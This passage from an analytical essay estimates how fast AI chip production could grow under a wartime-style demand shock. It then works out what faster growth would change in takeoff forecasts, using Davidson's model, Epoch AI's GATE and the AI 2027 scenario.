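Limits outside the chip industry, on power and money, make the highest rows hard to believe. Dean puts the power needed for each H100-equivalent in 2027 at 550 watts. If chips keep getting 40% more energy-efficient each year, that falls to about 200 watts by 2030, and the 7.1 billion made that year would need 1,400 gigawatts, slightly more than the 1,350 or so that Dean gives for US generating capacity in 2027. Dean puts the cost of each H100-equivalent in 2027 at $15,000. If that halves every two and a half years, as it has historically, the 7.1 billion would cost about $46 trillion, or one and a half times US GDP. Even if output followed its present trend,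 the chips made in 2030 would cost around $6 trillion. Buyers could pay for the top row only if AI had already made the world economy much larger.

The assumption of steady design progress could also be wrong. Some past gains came from using less precise numbers, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds little room left for further reductions, now that developers commonly use 8 or 4 bits. If performance per area improved 1.2x a year instead of 1.35x, 2030 output would be about 30% lower in every row that uses the 1.35x rate.

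### Chips have already had a demand shock

Demand for AI chips rose suddenly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and chipmakers' response is the most direct evidence on whether wartime growth rates transfer to chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 221,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2022 and 1.07 million in the same quarter of 2024. That is growth of 2.2x a year in the number of chips and 3.4x in computing power. Wartime aircraft output grew an average of 2.1x to 2.7x a year, measured by weight or value, so Nvidia's suppliers expanded at about the low end of that range.

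The growth rate also depends on the starting quarter. Nvidia's sales dipped at the end of 2022 while it was switching chip generations, and growth from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the fourth quarter of 2023 was 2.7x, almost exactly the fighter rate. The two-year figure is safer because it starts before the dip.

This episode shows that chip production can grow at a wartime pace, at least from a small base. It also undermines applying the 1.4 to 2.2 ratio to chips, because today's growth already follows a shock. Leading AI companies say they want to buy more chips than they can get, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Multiplying the current rate by 2.2 would count much of this surge in demand twice.

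Today's chip industry more closely resembles a wartime industry that was already rearming when a second shock arrived. If the shock is dated to Pearl Harbor, the ratio for the US War Department's deliveries is only 1.2. Multiplying Dean's 1.65x by that ratio gives chip growth of 2x a year and about 1.1 billion H100-equivalents in 2030. This is a single, rough comparison, but the ratio for fighters fits less well because it starts from an industry with few orders.

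### What could chipmakers convert?

Wartime planners could draw on a large civilian industry with thousands of suppliers, whereas the AI chip industry has very few. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. All of them rely on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. If any of these companies expands slowly, the others can do little to make up for it.

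Two of the three stages also have almost no capacity left to convert, so expanding them now depends on new production lines. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. New packaging lines later brought their share of packaging down to 80–85%, but the designers were buying nearly all the memory by the second half of the year.

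Processors are different because phones, PCs and networking equipment use most of the advanced wafers, which could go to AI processors instead. This conversion is easier than any in the wartime record. Ford had to design thousands of machine tools before it could make aircraft engines, whereas TSMC can make AI processors on the same production lines as phone processors. AI companies mostly need to outbid the phone makers, then wait about 16 weeks between fabrication and the sale of finished chips. Something similar has begun in memory. The manufacturers that supply memory for AI also supply it for phones, cars and games consoles, and Epoch AI reports that AI demand raised memory prices for all three in 2025.

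AI chips used about 12% of the world's advanced wafer supply in 2025. If AI chip output grows 1.65x a year and wafer capacity 1.15x, that share reaches about 25% in 2027. If AI buyers then took every advanced wafer by 2030, leaving none for phones or computers, AI chip output would grow about sixfold in three years, or 1.8x a year. With better chip designs, compute would grow about 2.5x a year, so even this extreme reallocation would only keep the present trend going until 2030.

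To grow at the fighter rate instead, chipmakers would need to take every wafer from other customers, and wafer capacity would also have to expand nearly 1.8x a year. The true limit may be tighter, because AI chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which are only part of the advanced supply. But the estimate of 15% capacity growth is for ordinary conditions, and manufacturers would presumably build faster if buyers were desperate.

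A reallocation on the scale of the war economy would yield less. If AI's share of advanced wafers rose from 12% to 40% over three years, much as war production's share of American output did, and capacity grew 15% a year, AI chip output would grow 1.7x a year, about the rate Dean expected in peacetime.

By the same arithmetic, Dean's slowdown to 1.25x seems to come too early. With three-quarters of the wafers still going to other products in 2027, AI companies could keep outbidding other buyers for two or three more years if memory and packaging kept up. Once AI chips used most of the supply, growth would have to fall towards the rate at which manufacturers add new production lines. Epoch AI expects advanced processors to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, but it gives no date for a limit as strict as Dean's.

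### Larger budgets and slow construction

The most common reply to worries about chip supply is that AI companies can easily afford more factories. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, which Dean co-wrote, calls this the "fab capex overhang", meaning that chip factories cost very little compared with what buyers will pay for the chips. TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, or about $30 billion a year. Nvidia uses around a fifth of TSMC's capacity, so its chips account for about $6 billion a year of that investment. Nvidia was expected to earn about $200 billion in revenue from those chips in 2025. Its profits that year could have paid for TSMC's investment over the previous three years.

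These figures are strong evidence that the cost of factories will not stop the expansion, but weaker evidence about its speed. A commenter on the post objected that the numbers don't show whether the plants TSMC already planned would fall short of demand. The memory industry is a better test of speed, because customers there have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the ASML machines to equip them. The industry still expects the shortage to last through 2027.

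Suppliers may also hold back from building because they fear demand will collapse. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes how makers of gas turbines, which data centres need for power, expanded in the early 2000s to meet a boom in electricity demand that never came. The excess capacity nearly bankrupted some of them. A new factory takes decades to pay for itself at ordinary margins, but an AI company's order covers only a few years.

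In the Second World War, the American government removed this risk by paying for the plants itself. AI companies could do the same by paying in advance or guaranteeing purchases, and the offers to SK Hynix are a step in that direction. This wartime practice is probably the easiest to transfer, since it depends on contracts and money and the buyers have plenty of both. It would help most if companies signed the contracts years before they needed the chips. Britain and France similarly paid for American aircraft-engine plants before the United States entered the war.

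Construction is much harder to speed up with money. CNAS found that new chip manufacturing capacity takes years to build, so a shock at the end of 2027 would come too late to affect most of the chips made in 2028 and 2029. If output stayed on Dean's 1.65x path for those two years and the wartime ratios applied only in 2030, manufacturers would make between 0.9 and 1.5 billion H100-equivalents that year, compared with 1.8 to 7.1 billion if the ratios applied from the first day.

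The delayed range is the most defensible wartime-based estimate for chips, although it still applies the ratio to an industry that has already had one shock. Its lower end would take nearly all the advanced wafers chipmakers could supply by 2030 if capacity kept growing about 15% a year. Its upper end would require capacity to grow about 35% a year from 2027, even if phone and computer makers received no advanced chips.

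## How much a different growth ceiling changes takeoff

Multiplying today's growth rate for AI compute output, 2.5x a year, by the highest wartime ratio, 2.2, gives 5.5x a year. After three years at that rate, yearly output would be about ten times what it would be at today's rate. Takeoff would speed up by much less, because better algorithms also make AI more capable. Formal models of takeoff combine compute and algorithms, so the effect of faster chip production depends on how fast algorithms are improving.

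### Effective compute and the gap to full automation

Tom Davidson set out the basic framework in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

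Davidson measures progress in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If researchers learn to train an equally capable system with half as many operations, effective compute doubles without any new chips. For the largest training run at any time:

effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Annual multipliers combine in the same way. If software improves 3x a year and the hardware behind the largest run grows 2.5x a year, effective compute grows 7.5x a year. Chip production affects the last term, which Davidson splits into the world's total spending on compute and the share that goes to the largest run. To exclude price rises, Davidson treats growth in total spending as growth in the number of chips.

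The gap is the extra effective compute AI needs to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much, but anything from one to eight seems plausible. The evidence is thin, and Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* fairly describes the estimate as resting on "a lot of hand-wavy considerations". In humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might add 110. A model ten times larger needs roughly 100 times as much training compute, which suggests a gap of two orders of magnitude. But GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements that large, or about five orders of magnitude.

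Davidson then estimates how long the world would take to cross the gap. According to the summary published by Open Philanthropy, a simple calculation with no help from AI gives about 8 years, and a fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gives about 12. Letting AI take over part of the research and production cuts that to 5, and the median of 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions is about 3. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* says the simulation draws on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" method for dating advanced AI and on economists' models of automation.

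### The wartime evidence in Davidson's estimate

Davidson expects investment to surge once governments and companies "wake up" to what advanced AI could earn. Buyers would then have more than enough money, and the limit would be how fast manufacturers could make chips. Davidson estimates that rate from three kinds of evidence, including munitions production in the Second World War.

The report gives continuous growth rates, which the table converts into annual multipliers.

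| Evidence | Observed growth | Range Davidson takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the chipmaker TSMC | 1.15x–1.34x | 1.16x–1.35x |
| Munitions output of countries in the war | Mostly 1.22x–1.57x, up to 2.2x in the US | 1.22x–1.35x |
| Time to build a chip factory, treated as a doubling time | 1.15x–1.42x | 1.11x–1.28x |

Averaging the midpoints of the three ranges gives a continuous rate of 22%, or 1.25x a year. Davidson also looked at revenue growth across the whole semiconductor industry, but found it the least informative and left it out of the average.

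Wartime production therefore supplies a third of the estimate, after being adjusted down heavily. The range based on munitions stops at 1.35x, well below the American rate, because chips have a much more complicated supply chain and manufacturers cannot refit ordinary factories to make the most advanced chips. Both reasons are sound, though they apply less to the lines that now make phone processors. However, that capacity can only move to AI once.

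The discount matters more than the decision to include munitions. In Davidson's simple calculation, the largest training run covers one of the four orders of magnitude by using a bigger share of the world's chips. The other three take about 7.5 years, at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Leaving out munitions would lower chip growth to 1.22x a year and add only two months. Putting the undiscounted American rate into the average would raise chip growth to 1.5x a year and cut the time to 6.3 years. Using only the American rate of 2.2x would cut it to 4.6 years.

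The full simulation is less sensitive to this choice because AI increasingly contributes to growth. Davidson adds any increase in world economic growth to the growth rate of chip production. If automation raises economic growth from 3% to 5%, for example, chip growth rises from 22% to 24%. In a simplified version without bottlenecks, AI's contribution exceeds the original 22% once AI performs about 45% of cognitive tasks. The 22% rate, derived partly from wartime output, is therefore a starting point that AI can exceed, and the model has no direct ceiling on growth. It does cap the share of world output spent on compute, but AI usually automates everything before spending reaches that cap.

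Davidson's list of the seven most important assumptions does not include the growth of investment. The top two are the compute needed to train AI that can do every task and the size of the gap. Lowering the median training requirement with 2020 algorithms from about 10³⁶ operations to 10³¹ shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7.

Davidson also uses figures from the 1940s, and more from the Cold War, to estimate how fast spending on chip research could grow. American defence research spending grew about 1.16x a year from 1950 to 1962. Total federal research spending grew 1.12x a year from 1937 to 1953, though Davidson calls this figure "sketchy". Davidson settles on 1.19x a year for chip research after the world wakes up. In the model, hardware improves with cumulative research, so a sudden rise in annual spending takes more than ten years to have its full effect, which is too late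 to matter much in a takeoff of three to five years.

Some of these inputs now look low. Davidson said growth in chip production above 1.5x a year would be surprising, but the silicon area of AI chips has been growing roughly 1.85x a year. However, Davidson's figure covers all the world's computing chips, while AI chips have grown partly by displacing other products. Dean's forecast of 1.25x growth once wafers run short matches Davidson's rate. The model doesn't separate AI chips from others, which Davidson considers a weakness. It therefore cannot properly represent AI chips growing rapidly for several years by displacing other products and then slowing down.

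### GATE's adjustment costs

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, replaces Davidson's assumed rise in investment with a calculation. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption, AI hardware, research and other capital to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. As effective compute grows, it automates more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. In a review for Epoch AI, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had spent about three hours on the paper, thought it handled the step from AI earnings to new chip factories better than earlier takeoff models.

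Without adjustment costs, such a planner would build an enormous number of chip factories as soon as they became profitable. GATE prevents this by applying these costs to both compute and other capital, so the faster the planner expands either one, the more each addition costs. In practice, adjustment costs include overtime, training, rushed orders and equipment that sits idle until the rest of a plant is ready.

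A common textbook formula for adjustment costs shows how they work. If an industry has capital *K* and adds *I* in a year, the total cost is:

*I* + (*φ* ÷ 2) × *I*² ÷ *K*

The number *φ* sets how steeply costs rise with faster growth. If *φ* is 2 and nothing wears out, each new unit costs its normal price multiplied by that year's growth in capital. That is 1.5 times the normal price when capital grows 1.5x, 2.8 times at the fighter rate, and 4.5 times at the synthetic rubber rate. Any growth rate is possible, but the planner chooses a fast one only if the early output is worth the extra cost.

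This is a more realistic way to treat a production limit than a fixed ceiling, but estimating *φ* from the wartime record requires knowing how much more governments paid for speed, as well as how fast output grew. American army contract prices fell during the war for almost every kind of supply, which suggests low adjustment costs. But the government paid for many of the new plants separately, and factories became more efficient with experience, so contract prices could have fallen even if the government paid a large premium for speed. GATE's users can choose the strength of the friction, and a forecaster who thinks chipmakers could match the output growth of wartime aircraft plants would set it low.

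Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that, over roughly a decade, automation raises economic growth to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, or up to about 60% a year. Total American output grew by 9% to 19% in 1942, depending on the estimate. Even with adjustment costs, the model therefore allows an economy to grow several times faster than the American economy did in its best year of mobilisation. Growth could be slower if investors were less certain than the model's planner about what AI will be able to do, which the model can include as an optional setting. The model also leaves out technical progress unrelated to AI, which would raise growth.

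### Four orders of magnitude at different speeds

A simple calculation separates the effect of hardware from that of software. If hardware grows by a factor *h* each year and software by a factor *s*, the number of years needed to cross Davidson's four orders of magnitude is:

4 ÷ (log₁₀ *h* + log₁₀ *s*)

Only the figure of four comes from Davidson. The growth rates below are illustrative and constant. "Hardware" means the computing power used for the largest training run. Its growth rates are those discussed earlier for AI chip output, so they assume that the largest run uses a constant share of the total.

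| Hardware growth | Software improves 3x a year | Software improves 50x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x, with wafers limiting chip output | 5.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 2.5x, the present trend | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 3.8x, with chip output growing at the fighter rate | 3.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 5.5x, the present trend multiplied by 2.2 | 3.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 2.5x for two years, then 5.5x | 3.8 years | 1.9 years |

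Raising hardware growth from 2.5x to 5.5x a year saves 15 months when software improves 3x a year, but only 3 months when software improves 50x a year. At 2.5x hardware growth, hardware contributes a factor of about 66 and software 150 in the slower software case. In the faster case, hardware contributes less than a factor of 6 and software about 1,700.

Improvement of 50x a year is equivalent to doing about three and a half years of work at the 3x pace in one year. Davidson guesses that by the time AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks across the economy, it might have automated 20% to 40% of AI research and be speeding it up by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. At the upper end, improvement of 3x a year would become about 7x, and faster hardware would save about eight months.

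The last row of the table is the most realistic version of a wartime surge, because new chip factories take years to build. If hardware stays on trend for two years, the saving in the slower software case falls from 15 months to 9. In the faster case there is no saving, because AI reaches full automation before the first new factory opens.

Growth in the total stock of chips would lag growth in production only slightly. If the stock had been growing 2.5x a year and production growth jumped to 5.5x a year, the stock would grow 4.3x in the first year and 5.2x in the second, assuming no chips wore out.

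A developer could gain almost as much without any extra production by using more of the chips that already exist. Davidson expects the largest training run to have room to grow 10 to 100 times this way by 2030. If one developer immediately got ten times its previous share, it would have three of the four orders of magnitude left to cross. That would take 3.4 years if hardware grew 2.5x a year and software 3x, about as long as crossing all four with hardware growing 5.5x a year. Reallocating existing chips is the equivalent of wartime conversion, and a government that pooled private companies' chips could do it much faster than it could build factories.

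Uncertainty about the size of the gap matters more than any of these differences. If hardware keeps growing at its present rate and software improves 3x a year, a gap of one order of magnitude takes 14 months to cross, and a gap of eight orders of magnitude takes 9 years. Better evidence about how chipmakers would respond to a demand shock would do little to narrow that range.

### Superintelligence first, factories later

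*AI 2027* is an extreme case of takeoff driven by software. Its takeoff supplement puts an AI that can replace the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the automated programmer makes algorithmic research 5 times as fast as it would be with humans alone. Their estimate rises to 25 times in August, when AI can replace the best human researchers, and eventually to 2,000 times. These multipliers apply only to algorithms, while the supply of chips keeps growing at about the rate in Dean's forecast.

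Even an impossibly fast hardware surge would barely change the December date for superintelligence. If compute started growing 5.5x a year in March 2027 instead of Dean's 2.25x, the developer would have about twice as much by December as in the original scenario. If human researchers alone would improve software 3x a year, research at 5 times that pace would double effective compute in about six and a half weeks, and research at 25 times that pace in nine days. The extra chips would therefore bring superintelligence forward by nine days to six and a half weeks, but in reality almost none of them would arrive in time.

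The wartime figure matters much more for the factories and robots that follow. The scenario's 60-fold rise in robot output would take 4 years at the fighter rate of 2.8x and 5.5 years at the lower aircraft rate of 2.1x. Even if superintelligent managers made everything happen five times faster, it would take 10 months at the fighter rate and 13 months at the aircraft rate. A reader who doubts that factories can expand at wartime rates has good reason to forecast a later robot economy, but little reason to forecast later superintelligence.

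In that case, the interval between the two events would grow. For months or years, an AI might outperform people at every intellectual task while still depending on human workers and existing factories. Open Philanthropy's summary similarly distinguishes what AI can do from its effect on the world. Davidson generally expects the effect to come more slowly because organisations and governments delay deployment, but allows that a superhuman AI might remove some of those delays very quickly. It could persuade regulators more easily than it could speed up physical processes, such as heating a furnace.

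The forecast's later revisions, which delay automated coding by about three to five years, make hardware growth somewhat more important. Over three extra years, compute production would grow 16-fold at 2.5x a year but only 5-fold at 1.7x. Over five, it would grow 98-fold at the faster rate and 14-fold at the slower one. The time needed to reach automated coding would also depend partly on that growth, because developers need larger training runs to get there. Once a rapid software takeoff had started, the ceiling would again matter little to its speed, but it would still help determine how many copies of the resulting AI anyone could run.

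### When research needs more chips

This reasoning holds only if AI researchers can make rapid progress with the chips they already have. Testing an algorithm usually means training a model with it, and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Even a million AI researchers could therefore spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Davidson's model allows for this by giving experimental compute the same role in software research that machinery has in manufacturing. It also assumes that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The strength of that effect is third on Davidson's list of important assumptions. Davidson estimates about a 65% chance of a temporary "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on roughly fixed hardware.

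The opposite extreme from *AI 2027* is to assume that experimental compute is the only scarce input to research. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces about 1.25 doublings in software quality. If research effort grew as fast as compute, software would improve about 3.1x a year when hardware grew 2.5x, and 8.4x a year when hardware grew 5.5x. Faster chip production would then speed up algorithmic progress as well as allow larger training runs.

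Under those assumptions, crossing four orders of magnitude takes 7.7 years at 1.7x hardware growth, 4.5 years at 2.5x and 2.4 years at 5.5x. Raising hardware growth from 2.5x to 5.5x cuts the time by 46%, compared with 28% if software improves at a fixed 3x a year and 14% at a fixed 50x. The 46% doesn't depend on Davidson's figure of 1.25, because changing that figure would scale both times by the same factor.

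The truth is probably between these extremes. Researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, and an AI with better judgement would waste fewer of them. The AI Futures Project's model reflects this by treating experimental compute and coding labour as separate inputs that can partly substitute for each other. The more easily they substitute, the closer the result is to *AI 2027*'s and the less the growth of chip production matters.

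If substitution is difficult, the time needed to build chip factories becomes one of the main limits on takeoff. In the extreme case, two years at 2.5x hardware growth followed by a jump to 5.5x would give a takeoff of 3.3 years. That is 14 months shorter than with no jump, but 11 months longer than if the faster growth had begun at once. Ordering factories two years before takeoff begins could therefore shorten it by almost as much as the demand shock itself.
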